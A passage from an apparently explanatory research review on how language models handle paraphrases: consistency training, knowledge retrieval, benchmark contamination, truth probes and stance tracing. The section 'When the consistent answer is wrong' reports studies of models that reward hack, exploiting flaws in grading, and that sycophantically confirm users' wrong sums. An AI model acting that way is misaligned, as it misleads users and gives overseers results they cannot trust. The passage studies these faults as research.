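*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) applied this kind of training to language models. Its multiple-choice questions come from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). Choi kept questions that needed no accompanying passage and had at least ten words and at most three sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question once, giving three wordings of each.

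Llama 3.1 8B then answered each wording with the options in eight orders, and passed a wording only if all eight answers were right. Choi kept the questions where Llama passed one or two of the three wordings. This left 3,134 of 13,068 general-knowledge questions and 7,140 of 18,542 mathematics questions. Before this selection, Llama's accuracy was similar on all three wordings of the general-knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, it was 59.7% for the originals and 53.8% for Gemini's paraphrases, so some of the paraphrases may have changed the problem.

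Choi's measure of consistency, XParaCon, is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across a question's three wordings)

If a model answers a question correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four of the eight for the third, its accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5. Their standard deviation is 0.24, and if every question were like this one, XParaCon would be 2.1. Halving the standard deviation adds 1 to the score.

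Choi fine-tuned only the smallest model from each of three families, using 70% of the questions and a prompt that told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. The table converts XParaCon back into the average spread in percentage points, where a lower number means a steadier model. Arrows show the effect of fine-tuning, and the table includes the larger models for comparison.

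| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | Spread | Mathematics, accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 11.5 | 89.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |
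| Qwen 3 30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |

Choi concludes that fine-tuning made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. On general knowledge, fine-tuning closed between a quarter and half of the gap to the larger model of the same family. On mathematics, the small Qwen model was already more consistent than the larger one before training. Llama became more consistent but less accurate at mathematics, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

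It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Choi tested the fine-tuned models with the prompt to paraphrase first, but tested the original models only with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt alone might have changed the original models' answers.

Another explanation for Llama's gain, the largest, is that Choi had picked questions on which Llama was unstable, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look steadier on them. Gemini and Claude wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the results do not show how the models would handle paraphrases written by people or other models.

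### Training for agreement

In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues tested a model on wordings it had not trained on. For training, they put each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and had the model answer all of them. If more than half of the answers agreed, they used that answer as the label for every template, so they needed no answer key. They also added a consistency loss that pulled the less confident outputs towards the confident ones.

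This training raised Qwen2.5 3B's agreement between templates by 11.6 points and its average F1 by 8.9 points across 11 datasets. Training on the majority answer alone raised them by 11.7 and 8.4 points, so the consistency loss added little. In four experiments that held back five templates from training, agreement and F1 generally improved on those templates too. The training also raised agreement in 64 of 80 tests on a dataset the model hadn't been trained on.

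These results make it unlikely that the model had learned only the training templates. But a template changes the text around a question more than the question itself. Hejabi and colleagues also used log-likelihood scoring, which is sensitive to the template, so part of the improvement may come from correcting a problem that users would never see.

On three datasets, agreement rose without a real gain in F1. In one of them, WiC, the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Agreement on WiC rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The majority answers were least reliable on these three datasets, so the training led the model to give wrong answers on templates that might otherwise have produced right ones.

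Reinforcement learning can reward agreement directly. The method in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains a model that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. The model writes several answers to each paraphrase of a question, and each answer earns

reward = α × (average similarity to the answers to the other paraphrases) + γ × (similarity to the correct answer)

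Suppose the correct answer is Lyon, but the model answers "Paris" to every paraphrase except one, where it sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "Lyon". If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, "Paris" gets a reward of α on that paraphrase and "Lyon" gets γ. Training then favours the right answer only if γ is larger than α. Without an answer key, γ is 0, so training favours "Paris".

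The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B became more consistent on six benchmarks, with equal or better accuracy. For the two benchmarks with long answers, the researchers left out the accuracy term because the questions had no single correct answer. Training measured similarity with BLEU, which counts matching short word sequences, so two answers with the same content in different words scored lower than near-copies. An LLM judge assessed the content separately during testing.

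*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses a similar reward for giving the same answer when the options are reordered. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on one benchmark from 80.6% to 83.1% without lowering correctness.

Few studies compare training with a consistency loss to training on reworded copies alone. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares them for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. Before the extra training, OpenVLA typically gave the recorded action a probability of almost 100% with the original instructions (a loss of 0.0002) and about 7% with paraphrases (a loss of 2.68).

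After training with reworded instructions, the robot's success rate was 4.0 points lower on paraphrases than on the original instructions (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 2.0). With an added consistency loss, it was 2.8 points lower on paraphrases than on the originals (−8.0 to 2.4). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment does not show that the extra loss helped. Training with the loss did carry over to new wordings. The robot succeeded in 81.2% of attempts with phrasings absent from the training data, compared with 84.4% with the original instructions.

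### When the consistent answer is wrong

When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT only for consistency, it became much more consistent but lost most of its accuracy. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a related danger in larger models. They deliberately introduced faults into models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Most of these compared different samples or answer formats instead of paraphrases, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewording.

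One method trained a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained a cue known to trigger a fault. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, by an average of 48.5 points. But sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong sums, rose by an average of 10.0 points, though this increase was not reliable. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs.

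Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear only sometimes and strengthens those that appear every time. Their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so those answers became the training targets. Training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but had almost no such effect on the instruction-trained versions.

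### Losing sensitivity

A model that ignores harmless rewording may also start to ignore changes that alter the meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested trained models by searching for synonym swaps that wrongly changed a correct answer and single antonym swaps that wrongly left it unchanged. In one pair of Quora questions, BERT still called the questions duplicates after "difference" was replaced with "sameness" in one of them.

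The table gives the share of BERT's correct answers for which each search succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training method | Entailment, synonyms | Entailment, antonyms | Quora, synonyms | Quora, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Synonym swaps chosen to fool the model | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Random synonym swaps throughout | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
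| Synonyms and antonyms together | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Training with random synonym swaps gave the best protection against synonyms but the worst against antonyms. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed under any method, so a standard test would have shown neither effect. The harm is avoidable, since training on swaps chosen to fool the model improved both results on Quora.

Poor synonyms may explain part of the damage. Chen and colleagues picked replacement words with similar embeddings, and in one of their rewordings employers "have incessant to operate" vehicles. If some swaps change a sentence's meaning but its label stays the same, the model learns to overlook such changes.

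The last row of the table comes from a loss that uses both kinds of swap:

extra loss = max(0, d(x, synonym version) + m − d(x, antonym version))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, and m is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 away from the original and the antonym version is 0.5 away, the extra loss is 0.2 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.7. Training reduces this loss by moving the synonym version closer to the original and the antonym version farther away.

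This made BERT much more sensitive to antonyms but reduced the protection against synonyms. However, the test and training swaps came from the same word lists, so a model could do well by treating any listed antonym as a sign of changed meaning. That would not help it with sentences that reverse a flight's origin and destination.

A consistency loss could also cover near-copies that differ in meaning. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models on relations between their outputs, with developers choosing the relation, such as equivalence or entailment. A developer could then require the same answer for a paraphrase and a different one for a near-copy.

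### Matching the method to the fault

Reworded copies are the safer choice when a model fails on a known kind of wording and the correct answers are available. The labels still train the model towards the right answer, and the developer can check that the added sentences have kept their meaning. The copies are most likely to help when there are only a few hundred original examples. With a large pretrained model, they are worth adding only if a test on reworded inputs reveals a fault.

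A consistency loss or majority vote suits a model that usually answers correctly but changes its answer on some paraphrases, especially when there is plenty of unlabelled text. Developers should first check the majority answers against a small labelled sample. If these are often wrong, they should train the model on correct answers before training it for consistency.

Neither method suits a model that misses swapped roles, negations or changed numbers, and both can make this problem worse. Such a model needs training examples in which a small edit changes the label, such as the non-paraphrases in PAWS, along with examples in which a similar edit leaves the label unchanged.

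Sometimes inconsistent answers come partly from retrieval. In the retrieval experiments, paraphrases of a TriviaQA question often brought up different documents, and an LLM judge gave Llama's answers a consistency score of 77.8. Giving Llama the same documents for every paraphrase raised the score to 88.5 without any training. A developer could therefore make retrieval more consistent across paraphrases before retraining the model that writes the answers.

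## Do models store facts or particular wordings?

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another may have learned the fact in a form that only some wordings can retrieve. Or it may have memorised the first question with its answer and learned little else about the subject. These cases are hard to tell apart in commercial models because few companies publish their training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on facts they had invented.

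### Facts that a question cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. One entry describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and worked at Meta Platforms.

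They trained a small GPT-2-type network (124 million parameters) on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The network had been trained on the second group's biographies but not on any questions about them, so it had to draw on the biographies to answer.

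With one biography per person, the network memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the beginning of a biography, it predicted the start of the next detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name, and averaged about 5% on the other five details. A network more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the test questions.

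The table shows what happened when each person had more varied biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, usual sentence order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, usual order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Rewording sentences made the facts much easier to retrieve, but reordering the same sentences helped more, so the benefit came only partly from varied wording.

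To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, here a person's employer, from the numbers inside a model. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information.

In the network trained on one biography per person, a probe applied right after the person's name identified the start of the employer's name only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common one. Just before the employer appeared in the text, the probe was right nearly every time. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, such as the birth date and the university, rather than from the name alone. A question supplies only the name, so the network could not use it to recall the employer. When the network was trained on five shuffled wordings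 of each biography, the probe was almost always right immediately after the name.

Two other results make it unlikely that large language models fail this badly. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, the network correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. Questions made up about 80% of that training data, a far larger share than in ordinary web text. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest. The web contains many differently worded accounts of famous people, and training on them may help a model retrieve facts about obscure people, even facts that appear only once in its training data.

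The experiment shows that a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Even a score of 96.6% shows only that the model can look up a detail when given a name. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that finding a person from a fact about them succeeded virtually 0% of the time, whatever the prompt, even when the model had stored the facts perfectly. They found similar weaknesses in GPT-4, which is now an old model.

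### Rewording the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers have a small language model rewrite rare but important texts before pretraining, preferably changing the order of the sentences. The small model can do this without having learned the facts, because it only has to restate them. They argue that waiting until fine-tuning is often too late, because the model being trained may already have stored the facts in a form it can't use to answer questions. Their results were similar for biographies that a Llama model had written in a more natural style, though the people in them were also invented.

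Janeiro and colleagues found that the wording of the training text also affects test scores, even when models learn the same content. Rewriting at scale carries another risk, because a language model that writes training text may reproduce test questions in other words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in a training set that an OpenAI model had generated.

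### Can rewording expose memorised questions?

If a model has memorised the exact text of a test question, rewording the question should make it harder to recognise and lower the model's score. A lower score can therefore be a sign of contamination, but it can also occur because the rewording changed the question's meaning or made the wording harder.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered about 600 school science questions, both as originally worded and as paraphrased by the other model. Both scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases in each of two question sets. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation as a possible cause but did not check the training data. Navarro Carranza also found that some paraphrases added or left out information.

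Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, allow for differences in difficulty by giving both versions of a test to a set of reference models. They match the reference models' scores by rank, so that the tenth-best score on the reworded test corresponds to the tenth-best on the original, and fit a smooth curve H to the matched scores. The estimated inflation of a model's score is then

δ = score on the original test − H(score on the comparison test)

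In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test. Judging by the reference models, it should score 37% on the original test, which is harder. It scores 72%, so the result is inflated by 72 − 37 = 35 points.

The comparison test can use rewordings, new questions in the same style, or questions from another benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues tried the first two kinds on 61 versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 that they had deliberately contaminated, 46 by training on original test questions and 15 by training on rewordings. The reworded tests detected contamination in 89% of the 46, and the new questions detected it in 98% of all 61.

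On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, most of the models that the reworded test failed to detect had trained on rewordings or had gone through the questions only once. Dekoninck and colleagues consider both cases more likely in practice than repeated training on the exact text. Even when the reworded test did detect a model, the new questions showed, on average, more than twice as much score inflation as the reworded ones.

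They also checked 20 well-known models released by early 2024. None did suspiciously badly on reworded questions, but results on new questions suggested inflated scores in five cases, by about 3 to 8 points. Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K, for example, appeared to be 8 points too high. An inflated score does not prove that the model was trained on the questions, because developers can also inflate scores by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, so they may also differ from the originals in ways that affect some models more than others.

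### Reworded copies in the training data

Yang and colleagues showed how far training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score. They had a language model reword the questions, trained models on the new versions, and tested them on the originals. In one problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day".

| Model | Test | Before training | After training on rewordings |
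|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Developers often remove test questions from their training data by searching for long sequences of shared words. On three MMLU subjects, a search for ten-word sequences found none of the reworded questions. GPT-4 found nearly all of them when it compared each test question with the most similar training texts.

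The experiment was extreme, since the models went through the MMLU rewordings 16 times, but it shows that a model can memorise an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the exact wording. Llama 2 13B even scored 80.9% on MMLU after training on a Chinese translation of the questions and options. It had already learned many ways of saying the same thing in pretraining, and it only had to match one version of a question to another. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks hadn't learned this beforehand and had to use facts from biographies to answer questions, which may explain why they failed.

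A steady score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence against contamination. Romanou and colleagues found small losses for most models, so these models probably did not depend heavily on the exact text of the questions. But their scores could have held up just as well if they had trained on reworded copies.

Newer work suggests that such copies are common, at least for programming problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates" in 1% of the pretraining text and all the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Semantic duplicates pose the same task as a test question in different words, pose a more general task, or supply the key idea for solving it. A language model judged whether the most likely matches were duplicates.

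They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The standard filters combined would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. However, the definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written one without having seen the test.

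Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any wording. Accuracy hardly changed when they fine-tuned on similar texts that were not duplicates. Fine-tuning on the reworded puzzles also hardly changed accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles. The model may have learned how to solve MuSR puzzles without getting better at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the detective puzzles, so a small improvement there would have been hard to detect.

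When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so this result estimates what such contamination could do and isn't evidence that Olmo 3's own MuSR score is inflated. If training on some of a benchmark's questions improves answers to all questions of that type, testing with new questions in the same style won't reveal the inflation, and only a different benchmark can.

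### Are older benchmarks more affected?

If memorised questions explain much of the drop in scores on rewordings, the drop should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to spread across the web. Lunardi and colleagues tested this by counting the models that did worse on mixed wordings than on the originals for each benchmark, then comparing the counts with the benchmarks' release dates. The correlation was −0.33, so older benchmarks tended to have more such models.

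With only six benchmarks, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.81 to be statistically significant. All six came out between 2017 and 2020, well before most of the models, so every model's developers could have collected all of them. The counts also depend partly on benchmark size, because smaller losses can be detected on larger benchmarks. The data are consistent with contamination, but almost as consistent with no contamination.

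Researchers have also looked for traces of memorised questions inside models. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained probes to distinguish questions that might have been in a model's training data from questions that were not. Such a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and date. After correcting for these differences, Braun found no reliable sign of contamination, even in models deliberately trained on test questions. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075) until Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction, which raised p to 0.0745. A failed probe does not prove that the trace is absent, because a simple classifier may miss it or be applied to the wrong part of the model.

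### Do internal signals of truth survive rewording?

Probes can often detect from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined whether probes still work when the statement looks unusual. They tested ten models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on simple true or false statements and questions paired with right or wrong answers.

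They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated sentences into French and Spanish, and negated them. To measure how unusual a statement had become, they calculated its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | the text before uᵢ))

Here uᵢ is the i-th of N words or word pieces, and P is the probability the model gives it. If every piece had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Less expected text has a higher perplexity.

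On the original simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. For most models and on all the datasets, this figure fell as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly. Size did not reduce the decline in the main comparison of models, where Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline and a small Gemma 3 model had almost none.

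Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of change, so the signal itself must have become harder to read. The decline can't be explained by a probe that had learned only the original wording. They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text, and that this probably contributes to unstable test scores.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not test ordinary paraphrases. A misspelled name can stop a model from recognising whom a sentence is about, even if it has stored the fact well. Translation also weakened the signal without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. The researchers note that it is hard to produce natural paraphrases that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning.

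Two studies did use rewordings and got opposite results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The paper's "honesty direction" separated the models' internal numbers almost perfectly on the original questions (at least 0.9997, where 0.5 is chance). It scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 other questions, which were reworded with synonyms, a new structure or back-translation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. But these rewordings only added stock phrases such as "To be precise" before the same answer, so they were a very easy test.

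Both studies trained a probe on original wordings and applied it to changed ones. If the probe fails, the model may still represent the information, but in a form the probe did not learn to detect. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information in its answers, as with Llama in Deng's PAWS tests.

### Tracing a changed opinion

In causal tracing, researchers change a model's internal numbers and observe what happens to the answer. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used this method to study political opinions. They asked two Gemma 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7.

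One statement says that organisers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate. Four kinds of rewording kept the meaning:

- the passive, in which a certificate should be able "to be requested" by organisers
- a sentence beginning "It is the vaccination certificate that"
- a sentence beginning "What the organizers of events should be able to request is"
- a verb replaced by a phrase, such as "make a request for"

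Two other kinds reversed the meaning by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable". People checked all the rewordings that a language model generated.

Rewordings that kept the meaning typically changed the smaller Gemma model's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the kind of rewording. Repeating the question in the same words changed the rating by less than half a point, so chance explains only part of the shift. Ratings of two different policies typically differed by more than 2 points, so content mattered more than wording. For the larger Qwen model, rewording changed the rating by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

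Some of this may be a reasonable response to emphasis. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" can suggest that they should not request anything else, so a person might agree with it a little less. Phrases like "make a request for", which hardly change the emphasis, had the least effect.

Huang and colleagues also report how often a model's stance changed after a rewording with the same meaning or stayed the same after a reversal. The rates ranged from 0% to 27%, and reversals caused the most errors. They count larger rating shifts after reversals as a sign of instability, but a model that understood the "not" should change its rating.

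To trace the shifts, they ran a model on the original statement and saved its internal numbers at the last position before the answer. Then they ran it on the reworded statement and replaced the numbers at one layer with the saved ones. If this restored the original ratings, the replaced numbers were enough to carry the difference. They measured success as

R = 1 − (distance from the original ratings after the replacement / distance before it)

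The distance is how far the probabilities would have to move along the 7-point scale. Suppose a model always answers 6 to the original and 4 to the rewording, a distance of 2. If it answers 5 or 6 equally often after the replacement, the distance falls to 0.5 and R is 0.75.

Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer restored the ratings best, while replacing only part of a layer's computation did much less. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this shows where researchers can undo the effect of a rewording, but not where the effect begins. The last position in a late layer already contains most of what determines the answer, so replacing it should restore the original answer whatever caused the change. For three of the four models, Huang and colleagues also traced mainly or only the reversals, because other rewordings changed too few answers. The evidence on where harmless rewordings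 take effect therefore comes mostly from the smaller Gemma.
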